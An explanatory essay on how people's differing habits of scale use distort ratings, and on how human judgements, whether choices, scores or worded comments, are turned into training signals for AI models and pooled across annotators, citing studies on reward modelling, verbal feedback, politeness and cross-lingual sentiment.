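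Other researchers measure response style with survey questions on unrelated subjects. If Nadia ticks "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" about trains, gardening and tax, they treat her extreme answers as a habit. This works only if, once scale use is taken into account, her answers to those questions are unrelated to the feeling under study. Benjamin and colleagues doubt that this is often true of something as broad as life satisfaction, which is related to most things that surveys ask about.

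### Giving everyone the same spread

Standardising within each person, as Machino and colleagues did in their study of modifiers, needs no extra questions:

standardised rating = (rating − person's average) ÷ person's standard deviation

Nadia and Tom both have an average of 5, but their standard deviations are 3.27 and 0.82. Their standardised ratings are these:

| Answer | Nadia | Tom | Average |
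|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| C | −1.22 | 0 | −0.61 |

Before standardising, A had the highest average rating, at 6.5 against 5.5 for B. After standardising, B comes first. If Nadia only uses bigger numbers to express the same strength of feeling, that is the right result. But if she has diabetes and really does care four times as much, standardising has removed a real difference and given the wrong answer.

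Standardising therefore assumes that everyone has the same average feeling and the same spread of feeling about the things they rated. Subtracting each person's average rating without dividing by the spread of their ratings requires only the first assumption, but it doesn't remove differences in slope.

The assumption is more plausible when people rate many different things, since a person who cares unusually strongly about insulin may care little about parking fines. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites advice to standardise only when a questionnaire covers many subjects, because with only a few, a person's typical answer may reflect their opinion of those subjects. People also need to rate the same things. Someone who saw only excellent answers would rightly have a high average, and subtracting that average from their ratings would make those answers look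 ordinary.

### Ranking instead of rating

People who rank options cannot favour the middle or the ends of a scale. Harzing and colleagues compared ranking with rating among business students. In their second survey, MBA students rated 29 features of an ideal job and ranked possible responses to problems at work. In one scenario, a manager hears a superior make a technical mistake in front of clients. Students ranked the three best responses from options such as correcting the mistake politely, taking the blame or saying nothing until afterwards.

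The researchers then grouped 20 countries by how similar their students' answers were, and compared the groups with those in an earlier study of national cultures. The groups based on rankings matched the earlier ones better than those based on ratings did. The United States was close to Ireland and Canada when students ranked, but when they rated, the countries closest to it included Malaysia and Thailand. Harzing and colleagues suspect that the ratings grouped countries by response style.

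Language also affected rankings less than ratings. Countries differed less when students answered in English instead of their own language, but the reduction was significant for only 25% of the ranked responses, compared with 69% of the items rated on a seven-point scale. However, the students ranked and rated different subjects. Perhaps people in countries with similar management styles want different things from a job. Comparing the two formats on the same subject would be more convincing.

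A ranking, like a choice between two answers, removes differences in expression because it does not record strength. To calculate averages, Harzing and colleagues gave 3 points to each student's first choice, 2 to the second and 1 to the third. This scoring treats the gaps between choices as the same for every student, an assumption much like the one behind standardising.

Kutscher and Eid (2024), in *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, review evidence that formats that force people to choose, such as ranking, also take longer, are harder to answer and do not always produce better data. They let people choose a rating scale with 4, 6 or 11 points. Among 7,042 people recruited online, 55–58% used their chosen scale in the ordinary way, an improvement of 12–15% over scales the researchers had assigned. More than two in five people still showed some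 other pattern, so letting people choose their scale removes only part of the problem.

### Models that estimate attitude and style together

Item response models estimate a person's attitude and response style from the same set of answers. They distinguish the two because a stronger attitude moves answers towards one end of the scale, while an extreme response style moves them towards both ends.

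Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Extreme Response Style*, compare two such models for questions with four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One is a two-step "tree" model like those fitted to the PISA answers, in which response style affects only how strongly a person agrees or disagrees. The other, a one-step model, weighs all four options at once:

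chance of an option ∝ e^(a × position × attitude + b × end × style + c)

*Position* runs from 0 to 3, and *end* is 1 for the two outer options and 0 for the two inner ones. *a* and *b* set how much attitude and style matter, and *c* reflects how popular the option is.

For an item that few people agree with, this means that style affects whether a person agrees. With the settings from one of the researchers' simulations, a person with an average attitude and an average style agrees about 10% of the time. If their style is one standard deviation more extreme, they agree only about 5% of the time, because the more extreme style pulls them mostly towards "strongly disagree", the nearer end. In the tree model, the change in style would not affect how often they agree.

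The difference matters when groups have different response styles. Schoenmakers and colleagues simulated two groups with identical attitudes but response styles one standard deviation apart. When the items were hard to agree with, ignoring style produced a false difference in attitude of 0.25 to 0.51 standard deviations. Correcting for style with the wrong model still left a false difference of 0.15 to 0.20. The tree model corrected too little when the one-step model had generated the data, while the one-step model corrected too much when the tree model had generated them, reversing the false difference.

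Real data can produce the same disagreement. Schoenmakers and colleagues applied the models to what 2,863 students in Costa Rica and 3,389 in Malaysia said about how hard they worked at mathematics:

| Model | Malaysian average, in standard deviations from the Costa Rican average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for style | −0.36 | −0.42 to −0.31 |
| Tree model | −0.15 | −0.21 to −0.08 |
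| One-step model | −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.06 |

The Malaysian students look clearly less hard-working, slightly less hard-working or about the same, depending on the model. The researchers picked these countries because the models disagreed about them, so the example shows that models can disagree but not how often they do. In *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*, a tutorial on people's ratings of their own metacognitive competence, the two approaches gave similar results.

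The tree model fitted the Costa Rican and Malaysian answers best. In the later study, Schoenmakers and colleagues found that some version of the tree model fitted best in about 80% of 1,457 PISA datasets. Some evidence also suggests that these models measure what they should. Zhang and Wang (2020), in *Validity of Three IRT Models for Measuring and Controlling Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles*, found that the models' estimates of attitude were moderately related to a separate measure of the attitude and unrelated to separate measures of response style.

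But a good fit cannot prove that the differences a model attributes to style are only differences in expression. Someone who feels strongly for some statements and against others will use both ends of the scale, and either model will attribute much of that to style.

### Wins, losses and extreme answers

An experiment can at least control the events that people react to. In *Affect dynamics or response bias*, Henninger, Vanhasbroeck and Tuerlinckx analysed data from 1,398 people who each played 140 rounds of a game. In each round, players chose one of four doors, won or lost up to 50p, and rated how they felt. The experimenters had fixed the outcomes in advance and varied only their order.

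Afterwards, participants answered 17 questions about the experiment on a seven-point scale. Henninger and colleagues used a tree model to estimate each person's extreme response style from those answers. They then checked whether this style predicted how much the person's mood ratings changed with the money, and how much the ratings varied for other reasons.

People with a more extreme style had more variable ratings, even after the researchers accounted for the money and the previous rating. A one-unit increase in style, on a measure that ran from −1.2 to 1.56, went with a 9% to 13% increase in variability, depending on the mood measure. Henninger and colleagues describe this as an increase in the standard deviation, but in their equation it is an increase in the variance, which would raise the standard deviation by about 4% to 7%. Extreme responders' ratings did not consistently follow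 the wins and losses more closely than other people's.

That result does not fit well with the simple idea that extreme responding reflects a larger slope. A larger slope, whether it comes from feeling or from expression, should make ratings rise and fall more with the money. But people whose ratings varied more did tend to react more to the money, even after the researchers adjusted for response style (a correlation of 0.50 for overall mood). So there may be something like a difference in slope that the questionnaire did not capture.

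The experiment could not make everyone feel equally strongly, since 50p matters more to some people than to others. The questionnaire was also partly related to mood, because some questions asked how much the wins and losses had affected participants. Strong answers to those questions could reflect strong feelings.

### Comparing utility between people

Economists and philosophers have argued over the same problem for nearly a century. One common way to measure utility uses gambles. If Nadia is indifferent between getting answer B for certain and tossing a coin for A or C, then B lies halfway between A and C on her scale. But if all her utilities were multiplied by 10, or increased by 100, they would predict the same choices. So her choices, like her ratings, don't determine the offset or slope of her scale.

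Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. In a 1938 article, he recalled a story about a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but saw no scientific way to prove him wrong. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction but regarded that as an ethical assumption.

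John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people compare the strength of different people's feelings all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. If two people are alike in every relevant observable way, he argued, there is no good reason to assume a hidden difference in how much they feel. If they differ in observable ways, psychology may be able to explain why. For example, if Ruth grew up in a family that used "not bad" as high praise, her low ratings are weaker evidence of lukewarm feelings.

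Harsanyi's argument is a sensible starting point for people who behave alike, and a sufficient reply to the Brahmin, who offered no evidence of a difference. It helps less with Nadia and Tom, whose ratings do differ, because an observer trying to imagine how much Nadia cares has to rely on cues such as how strongly she speaks.

Other proposals set the scales by a rule. One rule equalises the range, giving each person's worst option a 0 and their best a 1. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defended a version of this in 1999. Another equalises the variance, which gives everyone's utilities the same spread, as standardising does. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defended it in 2020 as a way to give everyone an equal say.

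Both rules can depend on which options are on the list. Suppose Nadia and Tom also rate a fourth answer, D, which is so bad that both give it a 1. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, but the averages change:

| | Three answers | Four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range: A | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Equal range: B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Equal variance: A | 0 | 0.75 |
| Equal variance: B | 0.61 | 0.69 |

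With three answers, B wins under both rules. Adding D makes A win, because Tom's dislike of D widens his scale, so his preference for B over A counts for less. A fixed list of options prevents this reversal, but someone has to decide what goes on it. The stronger case for either rule is that it treats people equally, which is a reason to use it even if their feelings differ in strength, but not evidence that they feel equally strongly.

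### What behaviour, money and the body can add

Evidence from outside the rating can reveal misleading answers. King and colleagues quote Amartya Sen's example of Kerala, which had the longest life expectancy of any Indian state but also the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, with poor medical services, had one of the lowest rates of self-reported illness, but the life expectancy figures show that its people were not healthier than Kerala's. Researchers have no similar records for checking ratings of approval, so they have to look for less direct evidence.

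Actions are harder to exaggerate than words. If Nadia spends an afternoon campaigning for answer A and Tom won't spend five minutes defending B, she probably cares more. But she may have more free time or enjoy campaigning. Her choice shows that A matters more to her than whatever else she could have done that afternoon, and those alternatives may have mattered little to her.

Willingness to pay has the same weakness. Suppose Nadia would pay £5 to have her preferred answer used and Tom would pay £10 for his. If an extra pound matters twice as much to Nadia because she is poorer, they care equally. Correcting for income requires estimating how much a pound matters to each of them, which is another comparison of utility between people.

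Physical reactions such as heart rate, sweating and pupil size are harder to control than words. However, they mainly show how aroused a person is, and a delighted person and a furious one may look much the same on these measures. People's bodies also differ in their resting levels and in how strongly they react, so a fit person's heart may beat more slowly than an unfit person's when both are equally upset. Researchers usually find out what a reaction means by asking people how they feel.

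These kinds of evidence are more useful together because they have different sources of error. If Nadia gives up an afternoon she could have spent at paid work, reacts physically to the worst answer, and rates grey circles no more extremely than Tom does, then strong feeling explains her 9 and her 1 better than a habit of choosing extreme numbers. It would still be hard to tell whether she cares twice or four times as much as he does.

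## How does a worded judgement become a training signal for an AI model?

Developers can record a person's judgement of an AI's answer as a choice, a choice with a strength label, a number or free text. With the first three, the person has to fit their opinion into the developer's categories. With free text, a language model usually does this, and it may misjudge how strongly the person meant what they wrote.

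### One comment in four formats

Suppose Ruth and Sam each compare two answers to a question about renewing a passport. Both think that answer A is decent and answer B is neither good nor bad, so their underlying evaluations are 2 and 0. Ruth says of A, "It's fine, I suppose", and Sam says, "It's really good". A developer might record their judgements in any of these ways:

| Format | Ruth | Sam |
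|---|---|---|
| Bare choice | A | A |
| Choice with a strength label | A is slightly better | A is much better |
| Score out of 10 | A: 5, B: 4 | A: 8, B: 6 |
| Free text about A | "It's fine, I suppose" | "It's really good" |

A bare choice records only the direction of a preference, which does no harm here but would if Sam really thought A was far better. The gap between the reward model's two scores then depends on how often annotators agree. If 97 out of 100 people think A is very slightly better, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the scores about 3.5 apart. If 60 think A is far better and 40 think B is slightly better, the gap is only about 0.4. A large gap may therefore mean that many people had a mild preference.

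A strength label keeps some of what a bare choice loses. One way to use it is to subtract a margin inside the formula:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B − margin))

Training widens the gap between the two responses' scores to make the annotator's choice more probable, with a push proportional to 1 minus that probability. Suppose the preferred response already scores 1 higher, and the developer subtracts a margin from that gap, 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". Ruth's "slightly better" then gives a probability of 0.5 and a push of 0.5, while Sam's "much better" gives a probability of 0.12 and a push of 0.88. Without the labels, both choices would have given a push of 0.27.

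The developer invented those margins, and nobody asked Ruth or Sam whether "much better" means three times as much as "slightly better". The label also brings back differences in slope, since Sam's judgement now has more effect than Ruth's only because he words the same preference more strongly. And it leaves out Ruth's "I suppose", which may mean she isn't sure the answer is correct.

A score records how much a person approved of each answer, but it reflects their baseline as well as their slope. It also leaves out the reasons for the judgement. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a redundant but correct answer and a compact one full of typos, which might both get 0.8. Some comments, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", have no obvious score. Praise is also easier to earn on a simple maths problem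 than on a hard coding task, so the same score can mean different things for different tasks.

Some training methods remove the strength of a judgement again. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model being trained generates several answers to one question, and the method standardises their scores, as researchers sometimes do with one person's ratings. Ruth's 5 and 4 become 1 and −1, as do Sam's 8 and 6 and any other pair of unequal scores, however far apart. The scores usually come from a reward model, and if annotators' habits affected which answer that model ranks higher, standardising the scores can't undo that effect.

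Free text keeps Ruth's hedge and any reasons she gives, but it has no numerical strength until a person or a model assigns one. If a language model turns "it's fine, I suppose" into a 6, that number reflects the model's estimate of what people mean by the phrase, which may not be what Ruth meant.

Turning a worded judgement into a training signal is harder when a modifier's effect isn't fixed. According to *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), which studies how language models turn intensity words into numbers, Cliff found in 1959 that adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" can act as stable multipliers of an adjective's strength. But Machino and colleagues found that the multiplier for "quite" seems to differ between Britain and America. Hedges are also a problem. A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues found that language models tend to assign different probabilities than people do to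 words that express likelihood.

### Training on written comments

Recent systems that train on written critiques mostly use them to identify what is wrong with an answer, and make little use of how strongly the critic worded them.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Such a model can choose correctly for bad reasons, since even a random guess is right half the time. The researchers tested several models on HelpSteer3, a dataset that includes human-written critiques. About 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

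Their solution is to give extra reward for critiques that resemble the human ones. GPT-5-mini picks out the main arguments in both critiques, ignores minor quibbles and measures the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving aside a penalty for badly formatted output, the reward is:

- 0 for choosing the wrong answer
- 1 for choosing the right answer with an overlap of 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ for choosing the right answer with an overlap above 0.5, where the developer sets λ between 0 and 1

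Suppose Ruth writes, "It's fine, I suppose, though it leaves out the fee", and Sam writes, "Really good, but where's the fee?" Both make the same main argument, so a model that notices the missing fee should earn about the same reward from either comment. The choice itself is just A or B, but the strength of the wording could still matter when GPT-5-mini separates main arguments from quibbles, because a criticism that the writer plays down may look like a quibble.

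On 49 hand-labelled critiques, the overlap measure was right 86% of the time with GPT-5-mini. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini directly whether a critique was correct, it was right 49% of the time. In two fairly small models, training with human critiques worked better than training on choices alone. People rarely write critiques, so the researchers trained another model to predict the reward where only a choice was available.

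*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses comments to locate the good and bad parts of an answer. GPT-4o writes a critique and marks phrases as good or poor. In one example, it criticises a summary for leaving out a character's worry about a manuscript being rejected, and marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor. Each token, which is a word or part of a word, gets +1 in a good phrase, −1 in a poor one and 0 elsewhere. Training then makes the tokens scored +1 more likely and those scored −1 less likely.

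The paper describes these numbers as encoding the critique's "local intensity", but three values can't show how strong a criticism is. "A bit long" and "unbearably long" both become −1. The length of the marked phrase matters more, since a mild complaint about a 30-token sentence adds up to −30 and a serious one about a two-token date to only −2. Softened wording would matter only if GPT-4o didn't recognise it as criticism and left the phrase at 0.

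A smaller model replaces GPT-4o during training, and it misses many of the tokens that GPT-4o marked as poor. It found 71% of these tokens in computer code, but only 22% in answers to general questions. These misses are probably a bigger problem than the lost intensity, because an unmarked fault has no effect on training.

Luo and colleagues avoid turning each comment into a reward. Their model learns to produce an answer from a question and the comment that the answer received. Afterwards, a developer can put a favourable comment in front of a new question, and the model will produce the kind of answer that tends to earn it:

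chance of an answer, given a comment ∝ usual chance of the answer × chance that the answer earns the comment

This method depends on strength of wording more than the other two. Suppose Ruth and Sam prefer different answers, and Ruth calls her favourite "not bad" while Sam calls his "fantastic". A developer who asks the model for answers that people call "fantastic" will get Sam's favourite, because Ruth never uses the word.

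Luo and colleagues' experiments couldn't reveal this problem, because GPT-5-nano wrote all the comments, some in the style of ordinary users and some in the style of professional reviewers. The model being trained learned to use the comments. On one set of maths problems, it got 68.5% right after a fully favourable comment and 17.1% after a fully unfavourable one. Its average accuracy across five maths tests was 27.0% before training, 32.8% after training on user-style comments and 35.3% after training on reviewer-style comments. The best version averaged 38.7%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%.

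The researchers still used numerical scores from GPT-5-nano to decide which comments counted as favourable. Most of the tests had right and wrong answers, so they show little about how the method would handle matters of taste, where people's wording is harder to check.

### Dissatisfaction that users don't put into words

Most people who use a chatbot don't write critiques of it, so a developer who wants to learn from everyday conversations has to infer approval from whatever the user types next. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested how much those messages reveal. They used English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. A user's message counted as dissatisfied if it came straight after a marked reply. Of the 824 user messages in 107 conversations, 147 (17.8%) counted as dissatisfied.

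Each method ranked the messages by how likely they were to express dissatisfaction. The researchers scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of correct picks as you go down the list. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about 17.8%.

The table shows some of the results as percentages. BERT-small is a small language model that the researchers trained on part of the data, while GPT-5.1 received only instructions. Outlier detection searches for messages unlike the others, and here it used an OpenAI model to represent the text as numbers.

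| Data and method | Random ranking | ChatGPT's reply only | User's next message only | Both | User's previous and next messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, BERT-small | 17.8 | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| English, GPT-5.1 | 17.8 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| English, outlier detection | 17.8 | 26.2 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |
| Polish, outlier detection | 13.2 | 32.8 | 15.9 | 37.5 | 16.7 |
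| Spanish, outlier detection | 20.7 | 34.5 | 25.6 | 41.0 | 30.6 |
| Japanese, outlier detection | 26.1 | 33.3 | 31.7 | 35.4 | 30.7 |

The best English score was only about 15 points above chance, so most of the dissatisfaction was hard to detect. BERT-small scored 33.1%, but it did almost as well when given only ChatGPT's reply, so its score is weak evidence that users' words reveal their dissatisfaction. GPT-5.1's results are better evidence, because it did significantly better with the user's message than with ChatGPT's reply. It did worse with both than with the message alone. In one case, a user pasted a line of code, and the GPT-based methods seem to have mistaken the change of topic for dissatisfaction.

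For outlier detection in English, the user's previous message helped most, raising the score from 20.0% to 32.8%, apparently because a change in someone's style can be a clue. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, then replied to ChatGPT's attempt with "SHORTER". Comparing people with their own earlier messages allows for users who are always curt, a little like subtracting a rater's offset. This comparison fails when the style stays the same. Another user typed "10 more", got ten more unusual uses for a brick, and typed "5 more". Few readers would guess that this user had marked the reply as dissatisfying.

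No method could perform perfectly using the text alone, because users marked their dissatisfaction before some messages but not before others that were very similar.

The pattern was different in the other three languages. The user's previous message helped little or not at all in Polish and Japanese, and in Spanish the result depended on how the researchers represented the text. Adding ChatGPT's reply to the user's message raised the score in all three. One Polish user repeated a request almost word for word after an unsatisfactory reply, but the method missed it. A Japanese user who corrected ChatGPT and restated a request had not marked the reply as dissatisfying.

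These samples are too small to compare languages. The Polish sample has 20 conversations with 20 dissatisfied messages, the Spanish has 6 with 6, and the Japanese has 26 with 50. Because the score is roughly an average over the dissatisfied messages, a single message can account for up to 5 points in Polish, 17 in Spanish and 2 in Japanese. Changing how the text is represented raised the Spanish score for ChatGPT's reply from 34.5% to 55.2%. The researchers also collected the Japanese conversations separately.

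The results suggest that a detector built for English may not work in other languages. They can't show that Japanese users hide their dissatisfaction more, although Saito and colleagues raise this possibility because other research has found that Japanese speakers disclose less about themselves.

### Hedges, politeness and indirect speech

When people put a judgement into words, language models recognise the obvious cues but judge less reliably how much those cues mean. In *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), several models rated the politeness of remarks from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each explanation relied on cues that experts consider important, and psychologists checked its judgements.

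The psychologists agreed with GPT-5-mini about "thank you" and "please". But they found that it often gave too much weight to "I think", "maybe" and "could you", which aren't always signs of politeness. In a similar task about emotions, it treated any positive cue as a strong expression of emotion. With Ruth's "it's fine, I suppose", a model might similarly treat "I suppose" as politeness when she has real doubts, or "fine" as warm praise.

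The psychologists looked at only 10 to 20 examples for each task, so their comments show what can go wrong but not how often. The politeness ratings were typically off by 0.8 to 1 point, which on a five-point scale could be the difference between a neutral remark and a fairly polite one.

Models have more trouble when a custom gives words a meaning far from the literal one. Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they may not mean and turn down things they may want. An Iranian taxi driver might say "Be my guest this time" and expect the passenger to insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 450 role-play scenarios. Where the custom called for taarof, the models responded appropriately 34–42% of the time, compared with 82% for native Persian speakers and 42% for non-Iranians, with 11 people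 in each group. Where directness was appropriate, the models were right 76–93% of the time.

Compliments and requests were the hardest topics. Prompting in Persian instead of English raised DeepSeek V3's score from 37% to 69% and GPT-4o's by 33 points, so the models had evidently learned more about taarof than their English replies showed. If the same is true when models interpret feedback, they are more likely to misunderstand an Iranian who comments in English than one who comments in Persian. However, the test mainly measured how models reply, and only about a quarter of the scenarios required them to recognise a ritual phrase. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may do better.

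An automatic politeness checker rated 84% of Llama 3's responses as at least somewhat polite, although only 42% met Persian expectations. A developer who used these ratings as a training signal would reward at least 70% of the inappropriate responses.

*VakyArth* (2026) found similar problems with four models in four Indian languages. The models tended to take indirect speech and soft refusals literally, and none recognised one conventional phrase as an invitation to stay for a meal. A model that mistakes a soft refusal for agreement gets both the direction and the strength of the judgement wrong.

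The strength of a feeling seems to be harder to judge than its kind. In *Enhancing Multi-Label Emotion Analysis and Corresponding Intensities for Ethiopian Languages* (2025), large language models were worse at rating how intense an emotion was than at naming it. They often answered that a text had no emotion or no intensity. If a model did this to comments about an AI's answers, people writing in Ethiopian languages would look like raters with a small slope, however strongly they had worded their opinions.

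### Do models score understatement differently by language or dialect?

No published study seems to have tested this directly. Such a study would have to compare people who hold the same opinion but word it differently, and check whether a language model scores the understated wording lower in one language or dialect than in another.

Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026) ran the closest test in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a smaller model, mDeBERTa, classify 500 French and 500 Japanese Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using the star ratings as the correct answers. The three large models were right about 95–97% of the time in both languages.

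Softened criticism caused errors mainly in the smaller model. It classified 39 of the 250 negative Japanese reviews as positive, and the researchers found indirect or favourable phrasing in 97% of those 39. Many began with a phrase like "The design is good, but". The large models classified 82–85% of those 39 reviews correctly.

In French, the large models made the opposite mistake. Each misread 14 to 21 of the 250 positive reviews as negative, but only 2 of the 250 negative ones as positive. Most of the misread reviews contained words such as *mais* ("but") or *malheureusement* ("unfortunately"). The models may therefore misread a customer who likes a product but mentions a fault as disliking it.

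The study left out three-star reviews, where a comment like "it's fine, I suppose" would most naturally belong. It also tested only whether reviews were correctly classified as positive or negative. A model could correctly classify Ruth's "not bad" as positive and still rate her as barely satisfied.

*Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) comes closer to testing strength, though it uses four small sentiment classifiers instead of large language models. The classifiers scored 7,350 Bengali sentences and their English translations from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The scores for a sentence and its translation differed by 0.20 to 0.42 on average, depending on the classifier. The share of sentences rated positive in one language and negative in the other ranged from 3.6% for the most reliable classifier to 28.7% for the least reliable.

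Style mattered as well as language. For one classifier, the differences were 57% larger when the Bengali was formal and literary than when it was colloquial. Two classifiers scored the English versions higher on average, one scored the Bengali versions higher, and one showed almost no difference. The scores mostly measure how confident a classifier is that a sentence is positive or negative, not how positive or negative it is. Some of the differences may also come from the translations.

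There is less evidence on dialects of English. According to *DiaLLM* (2026), only one benchmark, BESSTIE, specifically covers British, Indian and Australian English, and it tests whether models can detect sarcasm and classify sentiment. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) has models rate tweets, singly and in pairs, from 1 to 5 for qualities such as politeness, rudeness and aggression. Those ratings could affect how a model treats a blunt comment, but they don't measure how much approval the model attributes to the writer.

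Machino and colleagues' sentences would be a good starting point for a direct test, because British and American participants have already rated what they take phrases such as "quite boring" to mean. Researchers could give a language model the same sentences, tell it where the speaker comes from and see whether its scores change in the same way as the participants' ratings.

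## Whose judgements count for more when they are pooled?

When developers average ratings, people who spread their scores widely have more influence, but when developers pool choices between answers, the most consistent choosers do, however mildly they talk. Whether either effect is unfair depends on how much weight each person should have.

### Two standards of fair weight

Under *one person, one vote*, everyone's preference counts equally, however strong it is. Under *average utility*, a preference counts in proportion to how much the outcome matters to the person who holds it. Suppose Nadia really cares four times as much as Tom about a chatbot's answer on insulin. Giving them equal influence satisfies one person, one vote, but it gives Nadia's preference too little weight under average utility, which would count it four times as much as Tom's.

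The best-known argument for average utility is a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person and society as a whole choose consistently between gambles, that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is, and that society treats people alike. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use the theorem to justify average utility as the aim of AI training. They accept that it doesn't strictly apply, because it is about gambles and they measure the utility of definite outcomes.

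One person, one vote is practical because nobody has to compare the strength of different people's feelings. It also removes a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can't gain by misreporting their preferences if each question goes to a vote that records only which side they take. But a large group with a slight preference can outvote a small group with a great deal at stake.

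### Averaging ratings

Suppose 100 people each rate answers A and B. Sixty of them are restrained, with a slope of 0.5, and prefer A. The other 40 are emphatic, with a slope of 1, and prefer B. Everyone has the same underlying margin of 1, meaning that their evaluations of the two answers are 1 apart. Leaving noise aside, each restrained person rates A half a point above B, and each emphatic person rates B a full point above A:

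average voiced margin for A = 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1

B comes out ahead, even though A would win a vote by 60 to 40 and has an average utility 0.2 higher (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1). The result is therefore wrong by both standards.

A person's influence on the average is proportional to their slope. The combined slope is 30 for the 60 restrained people and 40 for the 40 emphatic people, so the emphatic group has 57% of the influence. Its preferred answer would win if the group made up more than a third of the people. Offsets cancel because everyone rates both answers. Even if different people rated A and B, random assignment would make offsets roughly even out in a large group.

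B would be the right choice under average utility if the emphatic people really cared twice as much. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this. If people report their utilities as numbers, a model fitted to those numbers by least squares will converge on the average utility of each answer, even without information about who reported what. But the proof is for reported utilities, whereas a rating also reflects the rater's offset and slope.

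Averaging also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. A restrained rater who learns that the developer averages the ratings can double their influence by doubling the gaps between their scores, as long as the new scores still fit on the scale.

### Pooling choices

Slopes have no effect when people only choose between two answers. Suppose the same 100 people, 60 of whom prefer A, choose between A and B, and the Bradley–Terry formula describes each person's choices. With a margin of 1, each person picks the answer they prefer about 73% of the time. A therefore wins with about 55% of the choices (0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 27%).

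Pooled choices can still go wrong when some people care more than others. Aouad and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of people and one option. Suppose the option is for a chatbot to end its answers with a joke. Compared with leaving the joke out, 70% of users value it at +1 and 30% value it at −4:

average utility of the joke = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5

share of choices for the joke = 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 1.8% = 51.7%

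The joke makes users worse off on average, but a reward model fitted to these choices would score it slightly higher than no joke. If the 30% valued it at −100 instead of −4, average utility would fall to −29.3, but the joke would still get 51.2% of the choices. People who already reject it 98% of the time can show stronger dislike only by rejecting it slightly more often.

A vote would also approve the joke, by 70 to 30. But pooled choices don't always agree with a vote, as this table shows for different numbers of supporters:

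| Share of users who value the joke at +1 (the rest value it at −4) | One person, one vote | Pooled choices | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | No joke | No joke | No joke |
| 50% to 68% | Joke | No joke | No joke |
| 68% to 80% | Joke | Joke | No joke |
| Above 80% | Joke | Joke | Joke |

If 60% of users like the joke, the pooled judgement is still against it, because its opponents choose more consistently. If 70% like it, the pooled judgement is in its favour, even though its opponents lose more from the joke than its supporters gain.

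The more erratically people choose, the closer pooling comes to average utility rather than a vote. If everyone always picked what they preferred, the joke would get 70% of the choices, as in a vote. If everyone chose much more erratically, as if their utilities were a tenth as large, the joke would get 48.8% of the choices and lose, which is the right result under average utility. This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve is almost a straight line for small differences in utility, so a preference four times as strong moves the chance of a choice about four times as far from 50%. Some inconsistency is therefore useful, because when people report only which option they chose, how consistently they choose it is the only sign of how strongly they prefer it.

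Wojtowicz and colleagues describe pooling as a kind of lottery. For each question, the lottery picks an annotator at random from those who judged it and does what that annotator would choose. Pooled fitting has the same effect on everyone's average welfare as this lottery if the chatbot faces the same mix of questions as the annotators did and a weighted sum of the answers' features captures each person's utility.

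The lottery favours people who judge more often. It is ten times as likely to pick an annotator who contributed 1,000 judgements as one who contributed 100. Even if everyone always chooses what they prefer, pooling is equivalent to a vote in which each person gets one vote per judgement. To give everyone an equal vote, the developer would also have to collect the same number of judgements from each person or adjust for the difference.

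The comparison with a lottery assumes that the chatbot picks answers with the probabilities in the fitted model, so that it tells the joke 52% of the time. But training usually pushes a chatbot towards its highest-scoring answers, and one that only maximised its score would tell the joke every time. A narrow lead in the pooled judgements can therefore give one side nearly everything it wants.

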